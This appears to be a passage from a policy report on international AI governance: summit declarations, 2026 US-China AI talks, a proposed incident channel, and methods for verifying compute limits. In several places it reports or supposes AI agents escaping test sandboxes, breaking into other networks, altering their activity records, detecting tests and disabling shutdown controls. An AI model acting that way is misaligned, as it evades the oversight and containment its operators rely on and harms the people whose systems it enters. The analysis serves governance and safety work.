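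China, one of the two countries that matter most for frontier models, can't easily join the Council of Europe's AI convention, the West's most advanced binding text on AI. It has not signed and was not eligible to, because only the Council's members, the EU and the other countries that took part in the negotiations may sign. Once the treaty is in force, the existing parties can invite another country, but only unanimously. China might not want an invitation, since the preamble opposes using AI for unlawful surveillance and censorship.

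### Four summits and their safety language

Britain started the series of AI summits in 2023 partly to get governments to discuss the most dangerous models. The summits produced only non-binding texts, and the table shows how the subject of those texts changed.

| Summit | Main text | China | United States | Britain | What governments agreed about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, including through problems of control |
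| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and a wider ministerial statement | Signed neither | Signed both | Signed both | Models might evade oversight, deceive people or copy themselves |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed | Declined | Declined | AI should be safe and trustworthy, with little about frontier risks |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Summit declaration | Signed | Signed | Signed | AI should be secure, trustworthy and robust, through voluntary measures |

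At the Bletchley summit, 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration acknowledging "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The wording is very close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control, and China signed it almost three years before Xi used that term about AI. A smaller group of governments and companies at the summit, which did not include China, agreed that states should help test powerful models before their release.

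The Seoul texts were more practical. Ministers agreed to work on defining the point at which a model's risks would become severe. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set their own risk limits and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. The Chinese government took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. China had accepted similarly strong language about danger at Bletchley, so such language can't fully explain why it did not sign.

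In Paris, France gave more attention to jobs, energy and public benefits. The American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement. Britain refused for nearly the opposite reason, saying the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. China signed, but that does not show it was more cautious than Britain, which had spent more on testing frontier models than almost any other government.

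The New Delhi declaration brought all three back together, with more than 80 countries signing. It was easy to agree on because it relied on voluntary initiatives and set no limits on frontier development. The summits gained signatories as their safety language weakened, though the choice of hosts and developing countries' growing interest also affected both the number of signatories and the language.

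Britain's position has remained fairly consistent. At the Security Council debate in 2025, its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that superintelligence was "on the horizon" and warned of new biological weapons and unintended escalation. He called for "resilience", which he defined as learning to use AI tools and embedding them safely in society. He pointed to Britain's AI Security Institute and its support for the International AI Safety Report, but did not ask for a treaty.

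### The G7 code and the safety institutes

In 2023, during Japan's presidency, the G7 wrote the Hiroshima code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The G7 asks them to test their systems, report incidents and watch for specific dangers, including models that copy themselves. The code is voluntary, though companies can publish reports on how they follow it. China is not in the G7 and had no part in writing the code.

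This code has lost prominence. Tanner and colleagues report that G7 digital ministers updated its reporting system in May 2026, but that the leaders' texts from their June summit in Évian did not mention it. The leaders devoted one declaration to protecting children online. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents, which could help if an agent escaped from a company's control.

Western governments have done their most technical work through a network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have compared testing methods and run joint tests, including some of AI agents. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in the network's name with "measurement, evaluation and science".

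China is not a member. Its own association of institutes appeared three months after the network's first meeting, but the network has not admitted it. The danger of revealing how to defeat safeguards is a reasonable argument for keeping China out. But when Kimi K3 got past a British testing sandbox in August 2026, British testers could not use the network to compare their findings with Chinese colleagues. Sharing methods for detecting deception, but not the most dangerous results, would avoid some of the risk to safeguards.

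### Whether to negotiate a treaty now

Kratsios's most persuasive argument against a treaty concerns the power a global regulator would have. To enforce a limit on frontier AI, the regulator would probably need to know who owns the most advanced chips, find out what the chips are computing and be able to stop them, though Kratsios did not describe how it would work. Authoritarian governments would help to run it, and they might use it to learn about American systems or demand strict compliance abroad while ignoring the rules at home. In Paris, Vance added that large companies may ask for safety rules that mainly protect them from competitors.

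Later events have weakened the other part of Kratsios's case. Ten months after he dismissed existential risk, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which was a much smaller danger but still a failure of containment. A year after his speech, the White House itself had a voluntary safety agreement with the leading American companies. His worry about authoritarian influence is still reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a narrow treaty that forbids a few dangerous behaviours and leaves enforcement to each country. Refusing to negotiate also has risks. Axios warns that the United States may be absent from any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

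Some European governments want more international governance of AI. In the same Security Council debate, Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis said that earlier generations had built institutions for nuclear energy and arms control, and that governments must now "develop new mechanisms" for AI. Denmark supported "a cohesive global framework for AI governance". Neither government specifically asked for a treaty on frontier models.

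MIRI, a Californian research institute, does want a binding agreement. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft, to be led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. They argue that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, that a failure would endanger every country no matter who caused it, and that there might be no second chance. If they are right, waiting for conclusive evidence is the most dangerous policy, because governments usually improve safety rules after accidents and couldn't do so after one that nobody survived.

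This case depends on superintelligence being achievable fairly soon and very hard to control. Lammy apparently accepted something like the first claim, but Western governments have not accepted the second strongly enough to limit development. A less dramatic argument for a treaty is that political promises may not outlast the governments that make them. The United States signed the texts at the Bletchley and Seoul summits, then changed course after an election. Treaties tend to last longer, although presidents can leave them too, as Trump did in 2019 with a treaty on medium-range nuclear missiles.

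The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, takes a position between these two. It did not expect the American and Chinese officials due to meet in September 2026 to produce a treaty, but it wanted them to share their concerns about loss of control and start discussing how to slow frontier development. Such talks would be much easier to arrange than MIRI's agreement, but they would leave each government free to change its mind.

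### How the positions compare

The table describes what each government has supported internationally, with China included for comparison.

| | United States | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | Coalitions of partners, the G20 and direct deals | Council of Europe, with support for the UN's scientific work | Summits and cooperation between testing institutes | The UN, with WAICO as a supplement |
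| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding on human rights, but no proposed treaty on frontier models | Mostly voluntary; has signed the Council of Europe treaty but not ratified it | A treaty to found WAICO; otherwise mainly norms and standards |
| Main risk | Overregulation, lost technological leadership and authoritarian influence | Harm to people's rights and a race to the bottom | Misuse, escalation and dangerous frontier capabilities | Exclusion, fragmented rules and loss of control |
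| Private companies | They lead, with voluntary commitments | Legal duties, through the AI Act | Voluntary testing | Each state regulates its own |

The United States and China have quite similar positions on whether international AI rules should be binding, although they sound the furthest apart. Both want each state to keep control of its own AI policy, and neither has asked for binding international duties on frontier developers. They disagree much more about the UN's role and American export controls. The EU is more willing to accept binding law, but it has used its treaty to protect human rights rather than to prevent loss of control. A government that wanted a binding rule against models that disable their own shutdown controls would therefore have no existing coalition to join.

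## What the United States and China have agreed directly

The United States and China, which have the most frontier developers, have avoided binding AI duties in every larger forum, but they have been discussing AI with each other since 2023. By December 2026 they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. An American minister also reported an understanding on military AI. These are political pledges, not treaties, and the two sides describe some of them differently.

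### The talks of 2023 and 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments would discuss the risks of AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) say the Geneva meeting stalled because one side sent political officials and the other sent technical experts. A former American diplomat recalls in ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* that past efforts turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated disputes. The main result of that period, the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, came from the two leaders themselves.

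### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo gave no date or agenda for the dialogue and did not say who would lead it.

American officials were more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, probably within four to eight weeks. Trump said he and Xi had talked about "guardrails". Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh report both remarks in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. Guo's statement includes neither the protocol nor the guardrails. The first formal round of talks came about eighteen weeks after the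 summit.

Beijing's silence about an American claim is hard to interpret. In May the White House also said that Xi had agreed Iran must not have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not affirm this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). In September, both governments said Iran should honour its promise not to build one. A claim that Beijing has not repeated may therefore be accurate, but it is weaker evidence than a statement both governments have published.

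### New York and Washington, September 2026

The planned September round began on Sunday 20 September, when Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan, and their staff continued on Monday, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. Finance and trade officials thus led for both countries, although China's foreign ministry had announced the dialogue in May.

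Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system* (2026). He presented it as a way to communicate rather than a treaty, Stanciuc writes, and Greer said export controls on chips were not part of the talks. Li called the talks "not bad". Xinhua listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal.

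China accepted the idea within a week. Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards the two governments published almost identical sentences, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. Both announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where China's State Council wrote "AI", and promised the next exchange "by" November where the State Council wrote "in" November.

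According to CBS News, the White House claimed that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text does not support this. Trump uses the new term for AI in general. Researchers use it more narrowly, and someone who read "SI incidents" in their sense could argue that the channel covers no system that exists today. The Chinese wording avoids this problem.

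Neither text defines an incident or creates a legal duty. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They announced no such document for AI.

Two days after the Chinese statement, Guo said China was willing to keep talking to Washington about AI but stressed the UN's central role, Xinhua reported. Trump said during the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

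### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent raised expectations before the next meeting. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue would include exchanging "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts had not mentioned testing.

Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected global AI regulation and warned that rules could hamper innovation. He also spoke of "joint guardrails", which is compatible with that position if he meant arrangements between the two governments without an international regulator. Xi said the countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according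 to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Trump lists super intelligence after farm products and energy as an area for cooperation, but the account does not mention guardrails.

Bessent said on American television the next day that the leaders had agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account does not mention this agreement.

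A rule covering "any" military decision, as Bessent first put it, would apply to a drone that selects and attacks a single truck, but a rule limited to "major" actions, his other phrase, might exclude that attack and most other drone strikes. Later in the interview, he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, which suggests the narrower meaning. A general who approved an offensive would satisfy that version even if AI then chose every target.

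*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The understanding is weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement, which both governments put in writing. Beijing has not confirmed it, and the only account of it is one minister's spoken summary of what Trump and Xi agreed.

Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the dialogue promised for November had taken place. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described it on 24 November as due that month.

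The table compares what each side said about AI after the three summits.

| Summit | Both sides | American officials added | Chinese officials or state media added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The governments would hold talks on AI | A "protocol" on non-state actors; talk of "guardrails" | The two countries should work together to improve AI governance |
| Washington, September | A dialogue, with the next exchange due by or in November; an incident channel | The leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" | Nothing further in the paragraph on AI |
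| Shenzhen, November | General support for cooperation on AI | Human involvement in military decisions; "joint guardrails" | Coordination against security risks; AI always under human control |

The incident channel is the only new mechanism that both governments have described in writing. It also comes closest to addressing loss of control.

### What the channel would need

A hotline alone would not be enough to handle an AI emergency. China and the United States already have a leaders' hotline and a defence line, and Elmgren and Koh describe how these have failed. Calls went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a collision between military aircraft near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. A call on that line requires 48 hours' notice, and in that time an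 AI agent could break into thousands of computers.

An AI channel would first need a definition of an incident. Elmgren and Koh propose defining it as a sudden event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This leaves out slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate. They would also use other channels for clearly hostile acts by a state, so that officials can exchange facts without accusing each other.

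The channel would need people on both sides who can understand the messages. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for the United States, and the foreign ministry and the cyberspace regulator for China, so that each side has both diplomats and people who know the models. They want civilian agencies in charge because governments tend to cut military contacts first in a dispute. They also want regular non-emergency exchanges so that the officials know each other before the first emergency call.

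Deadlines are more controversial. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to be voluntary because a government is more likely to join if it can't be accused of breaking a rule. But Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, its article on the November talks, that the two countries settle which events to report, how quickly, what to share, and what happens to a side that doesn't report.

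That comes unusually close to a binding obligation on China. The account cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations only for the plan to take up specific issues in November, so the demand may not be Beijing's position. No senior Chinese official is known to have repeated it. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

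Finally, the channel needs to protect secrets. A useful warning would include the addresses an attack is coming from, when it began and how to block it, but would not need to include the model's weights or a full account of how the model escaped.

### An agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Saturday. The agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu, where it copies files and slows down the computers. The company doesn't notice until Monday.

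The hospital may notice much sooner, and under China's four-hour reporting rule for serious incidents, Beijing could know about the attack the same day. Its investigators would see that a hospital had been attacked from American addresses. They would probably suspect American spies or criminals and have little reason to think of a runaway test.

Washington might know nothing, because Order 14409 would not oblige the company to tell it. California's usual 15-day deadline could leave state officials uninformed too. A government can't share what it hasn't heard, so an incident channel depends on domestic reporting duties. Elmgren and Koh accept that these duties are underdeveloped in both countries, but would start building the channel anyway because that will also take time.

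Even if the company called Washington on Monday morning, officials would have to decide whether the event qualified. One slow hospital network might not meet Bessent's requirement that the event affect national security, or Elmgren and Koh's that it need a large-scale response. In this case, it would be better to trigger an alert when an agent has entered computers in the other country without permission and its operator can't confirm that it has stopped, regardless of the harm. This would produce more alerts about minor events, but those would give both sides practice.

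The next difficulty is the software flaw the agent used. The hospital needs to fix it, but Chinese rules require companies to report such flaws to the government, and American officials would worry that Chinese state hackers might use it against other targets. The officials could tell the software's maker first and send the hospital instructions for blocking the attack.

Beijing might also not believe the message, because "our AI did it by accident" would be a convenient excuse for an intelligence agency caught inside a hospital's network. The Americans could offer the agent's activity records, but these would be less convincing if the agent altered them. A call alone cannot settle whether the message is true, but it can give Chinese officials a reason to investigate before they retaliate.

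The channel would be less useful if a criminal in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital. Beijing could not recall the model and might not know who was using it. Chinese engineers could still explain how the model tends to behave, which might help the hospital defend itself.

### Chips, copied models and unclear authority

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new restrictions also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that China had ordered few.

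American officials have kept chip controls out of the AI talks, and MacCarthy and Schonander think they should stay out. If Washington put them on the agenda, Beijing could use each safety proposal to bargain for better hardware. But Beijing wants the controls relaxed more than almost anything else in technology policy, and Chinese state media have accused the United States of confusing AI safety with a "geopolitical blockade", according to ChinaTalk.

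Export controls also give companies a reason to hide incidents. A Chinese developer that reported an agent's escape from a rented data centre in Malaysia would have to say where the agent had been running, and might reveal that it had used restricted chips. The governments could agree not to use incident reports to enforce export controls. American aviation has a similar arrangement, under which pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes can usually avoid a penalty. Rival governments would find this harder to arrange, because American officials would have to ignore evidence of chip use they are trying to stop.

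Accusations of copying create a similar problem. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them. Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property was due to be near the top of the September agenda, alongside the risks of frontier models. If a Chinese company shared records of a dangerous model's behaviour, American rivals might search them for signs of copying. Copying is also a safety issue because a copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, but that is different from an emergency and would be better handled elsewhere.

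When Bessent announced the military understanding in an interview, he also said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He may be right about the attacks, but the Chinese officials who are supposed to warn him about their models' failures now know that he might use their warnings to argue for staying ahead.

It is also unclear who can commit either government. Bessent leads the talks from the Treasury, but the Commerce Department controls chip exports and contains the government's main team for testing models. Bessent has played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. In China, He Lifeng outranks the ministers involved, but the trade mechanism he leads does not include the cyberspace regulator. An agreement on testing would need that regulator's help, and probably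 the laboratories' too.

Including AI in the trade talks quickly brought it senior attention but also tied it to tariffs. In September the leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months, to about 10 January 2027, and they may decide the truce's future at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the trade talks collapse, the AI dialogue could end too. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a separate standing body, modelled partly on the two countries' talks on military safety at sea. It would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents.

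### Whether to start with two countries or many

The case for starting with just the United States and China is mostly practical. They have most of the computing power that frontier models need. Two governments can also agree faster than the 193 members of the United Nations, and these two need a way to reach each other in an emergency now. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, argues in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that academic and business exchanges can't replace direct government talks, even if those talks start small.

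Nuclear diplomacy followed a similar path. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and later wrote much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before other countries joined. But many countries without nuclear weapons still resent a treaty that let the existing powers keep theirs. An AI agreement written by the two leading powers could cause the same resentment, especially if it limited what everyone else could build.

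Starting with wider rules would give other countries a say in risks they also face. An escaped American AI agent is at least as likely to get into a hospital's computers in Brazil as in Chengdu, but Brazil would have no place in a two-country channel. Yuyuan Tantian made a similar argument when it called for more countries' voices to be heard. Wider rules might also better survive a dispute between the United States and China, because an international office could keep taking reports even if the two governments stopped talking.

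The two-country approach is more convincing for emergencies. One government can warn another without an international consensus, and the United States would probably stay out of a wider system for now because Trump rejects global regulation. The two governments could reduce the approach's main disadvantage by passing alerts to any other country that an incident affects.

The argument is weaker for limits on what developers may build or release, which Abiri thinks the dialogue should discuss next. Two governments could agree on a test that every frontier model must pass, but a developer could move to a country that had not accepted the test, and open-weight models would be available everywhere. Washington and Beijing could still draft such a rule together if they let other governments change it before asking them to obey it.

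China's actions in 2026 fit the two-country approach better than its speeches do. Its officials continued to call the UN the main channel, but within days they accepted an American proposal for a bilateral one. Through the bilateral channel, China gains recognition as one of two leading AI powers and, as far as either government has said, has no obligations yet.

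## Could an agreement be verified, and would China accept checks?

The United States and China have so far made no commitments to each other about frontier models that would need checking. If they did, each would want a way to catch the other cheating, since the outcome in the earlier example of two racing states depended heavily on the chance of detection. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, argues that states may not be able to reach an AI agreement unless they can check compliance.

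### What inspectors would look for

A limit on training is the easiest rule to check from outside. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and somebody has to buy, house, power and cool them. But the number of operations used in training is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. In MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it.

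A ban on a behaviour, such as disabling a shutdown script, is closer to what governments fear, but breaches are much harder to observe because they use no extra electricity. Inspectors would need access to the model itself. Their tests could prove a breach but not compliance, because a model that behaves during tests might not do so at other times. TC260 has already described models that can detect when they are being tested.

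If a company must test its models, its records can show fairly easily that it ran the tests. It is harder to show that it tested the same model it later released and really tried to find faults. Outsiders may not see any of this evidence. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not publish the results.

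A duty to report incidents has a different weakness. A government that receives no reports can't tell whether nothing happened or a company kept quiet. If an AI agent escapes and attacks computers abroad, the victims may discover the attack, but if an incident stays inside the laboratory, only the staff are likely to know.

Much of the technical work on verification concerns training, although the best-known failures of 2026 were failures of behaviour.

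### How the checks would work

Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table also includes methods that don't depend on special hardware.

| Method | What the other side might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registers and supply records | Who owns how many chips, and where | Trade data are usable now; a full register needs some engineering |
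| Satellites and power records | Where large data centres are and how big they are | Usable now for large sites |
| On-site inspection | A building's layout, equipment and security | Usable now |
| Records or devices that attest to computing | Little if the design is good; model weights and training methods if it is bad | Versions that could withstand a hostile state need years of work |
| Shared evaluations | The developer's weights, or the testers' questions | Simple versions could come soon |
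| Whistleblowers | Anything the person knows | Usable now, with uncertain results |

A chip register would start at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that the supply chain is very narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at fairly few sites could therefore number each new chip and track it to a declared data centre. The register would also have to cover China's own chip factories, which Beijing has been building up partly to escape foreign control.

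Chips that companies have already sold are harder to follow. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner. They think further work could trace much of the remainder but would still leave about a million chips missing. Smugglers and shell companies could add to that number.

Timing signals can also help to verify where a chip is. Servers at known locations send the chip coded messages and time its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. But someone who extracted the secret key the chip uses to reply could have another machine answer in its place.

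Analysts can find data centres in satellite images without anyone's permission, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Electricity records also help if the power company cooperates, because a data centre uses almost as much power at night as during the day. But cryptocurrency mines use power just as steadily, and American officials have identified 137 of them, some using up to 500 megawatts. A state could also hide its chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Neither satellite images nor electricity records show what the chips are computing.

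Inspectors inside a data centre can count the chips, make sure nobody removes them and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say governments could start doing this immediately, and that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras to monitor nuclear sites. But routine inspections only cover known sites, and an inspector who has learned how a data centre is guarded could help a thief or a saboteur.

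To find out what the chips did, inspectors need records that the owner can't fake. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults and an owner could interfere with them. The developer could also save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would later pick one stretch, rerun it and check whether they get the same result. Inspectors would need computers that both countries trust, which do not yet exist.

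*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that needs no chip trusted by both sides. It sits on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and turns the data passing through into short codes called hashes, which work like fingerprints. The owner keeps the data. The inspectors keep the hashes, and a splitter in the cable lets the owner confirm that they receive nothing else.

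The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner must send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If one record in every thousand is false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Their device covers only the cables. A state could train a forbidden model inside the building and carry it out on a disk, so someone would also have to watch the doors. Missile factories offer a precedent. A 1987 treaty let American and Soviet inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain sites, and sometimes X-ray them, without entering the sites.

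Software can also try to recognise AI training from its pattern of power use and data traffic. Ansari cites a success rate of 95% when the owner cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested the method on an owner who disguises the work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same problem and adds that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors would have to monitor almost every relevant cluster to be confident about how people were using models.

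In shared evaluations, neutral testers would examine a model's behaviour directly. They would run agreed tests in a sealed part of the computer, so that they could not copy the model and the developer could not see the questions. A dishonest developer might submit a less dangerous model than the one it uses, but testers could compare the two models' hashes to detect this. That comparison would not help if the model itself hid its abilities. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing chips could protect either side's secrets from a well-resourced state.

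Whistleblowers can reveal violations of any of the four rules, including unreported incidents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use, but says their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Suppose each person who knows about a project independently has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 92% if 500 people know, but only about 10% if 20 do. Whistleblowers could therefore become less useful as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people need to know.

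Baker and colleagues recommend combining verification methods so that a state would have to evade several at once to cheat. It might hide a building from satellites, for example, but it would still have to explain missing chips and keep the staff quiet.

### A training run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, and one state secretly does a run of that size. It uses Nvidia H100s, which can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assume that each chip delivers about 40% of that in practice, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

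At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a single chip would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to perform 10²⁶ operations. To finish in 100 days, the state would need about 29,000 chips, which would cost about $900 million at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, the state's chips would draw nearly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

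A site that size is hard to miss unless someone has worked hard to hide it. In the one study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. The building can be quite small, but its cooling towers make it stand out, because only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one.

Inspectors could use satellites to find a large data centre, but they would then need access or records to find out what its chips were doing. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, and most of them have ordinary uses, so finding one doesn't prove a breach.

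Better training methods weaken this check. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. The next table applies that rate to the same chips and 100 days.

| Years after the treaty | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 13 MW |
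| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |

After two years, the site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. The classifier missed every data centre under 10 megawatts in its sample, though there were only four. At around one megawatt, a data centre can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. By then the run would also use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so it would be legal unless the governments had lowered the limit. A state could reduce the power further by using more efficient chips, or by using fewer chips for longer.

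Distributed computing makes the run harder to detect from the start. The state could divide its 29,000 chips among 30 ordinary-looking sites and connect them over the internet. This used to be impractical because chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but newer methods exchange much less. Ansari reports that startups have trained models across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models had up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by frontier standards, so distributed training is more of a problem for a future treaty than for one signed now.

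The state could skip most of the training by downloading a powerful open-weight model and using perhaps 10²³ operations to give it new abilities. On the same assumptions, that would take 29 chips running for 100 days and drawing about 40 kilowatts. Satellites would not find them, and a chip register would help only if it covered very small groups of chips. A limit on training is therefore most useful before developers release the weights of a model that would be dangerous if modified.

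### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Chinese leaders often call for AI to be monitored, but they rarely discuss letting foreigners do it. In the 2023 speech that MIRI quotes, Zhang Jun asked for stronger "detection and evaluation of the entire life cycle" of AI, and in Shanghai Xi called for monitoring, but neither offered to let another country's inspectors into a Chinese data centre. Their words could describe domestic regulation at least as well as international verification.

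Concordia AI's summary of Beijing's November 2025 white paper on arms control also includes no proposal to inspect anyone's AI. According to the summary, the State Council wanted consensus-based global governance of AI, quality controls for military systems and human control of weapons. It also warned about AI making dangerous chemicals easier to produce and mentioned a workshop on the subject that China had held with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW is an inspection body, so China has at least discussed AI risks with professional inspectors.

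Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that it is a mistake to wait for trust before cooperating. Cold War governments did not trust each other, she writes, so they used earthquake sensors, satellites and inspections. In her account, Beijing suspects that a testing system built around American companies' closed models would serve those companies, while safety pledges that no outsider can check do not reassure Washington. Neutral testers would partly address both complaints.

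Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, has criticised the lack of a binding verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to Concordia AI. The World Internet Conference committee has proposed shared tools for evaluating frontier models across borders and procedures for stopping dangerous experiments and deployments. Its work may reach the cyberspace regulator. The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 also wanted their red lines to be verifiable.

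AI Safety in China finds the wider Chinese policy community open to talking with Americans about the risks of advanced AI. In February 2026, for example, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. But agreeing to talk is much easier than agreeing to inspections, and no one in this community can agree to them on Beijing's behalf.

### How China has treated inspectors and foreign chips

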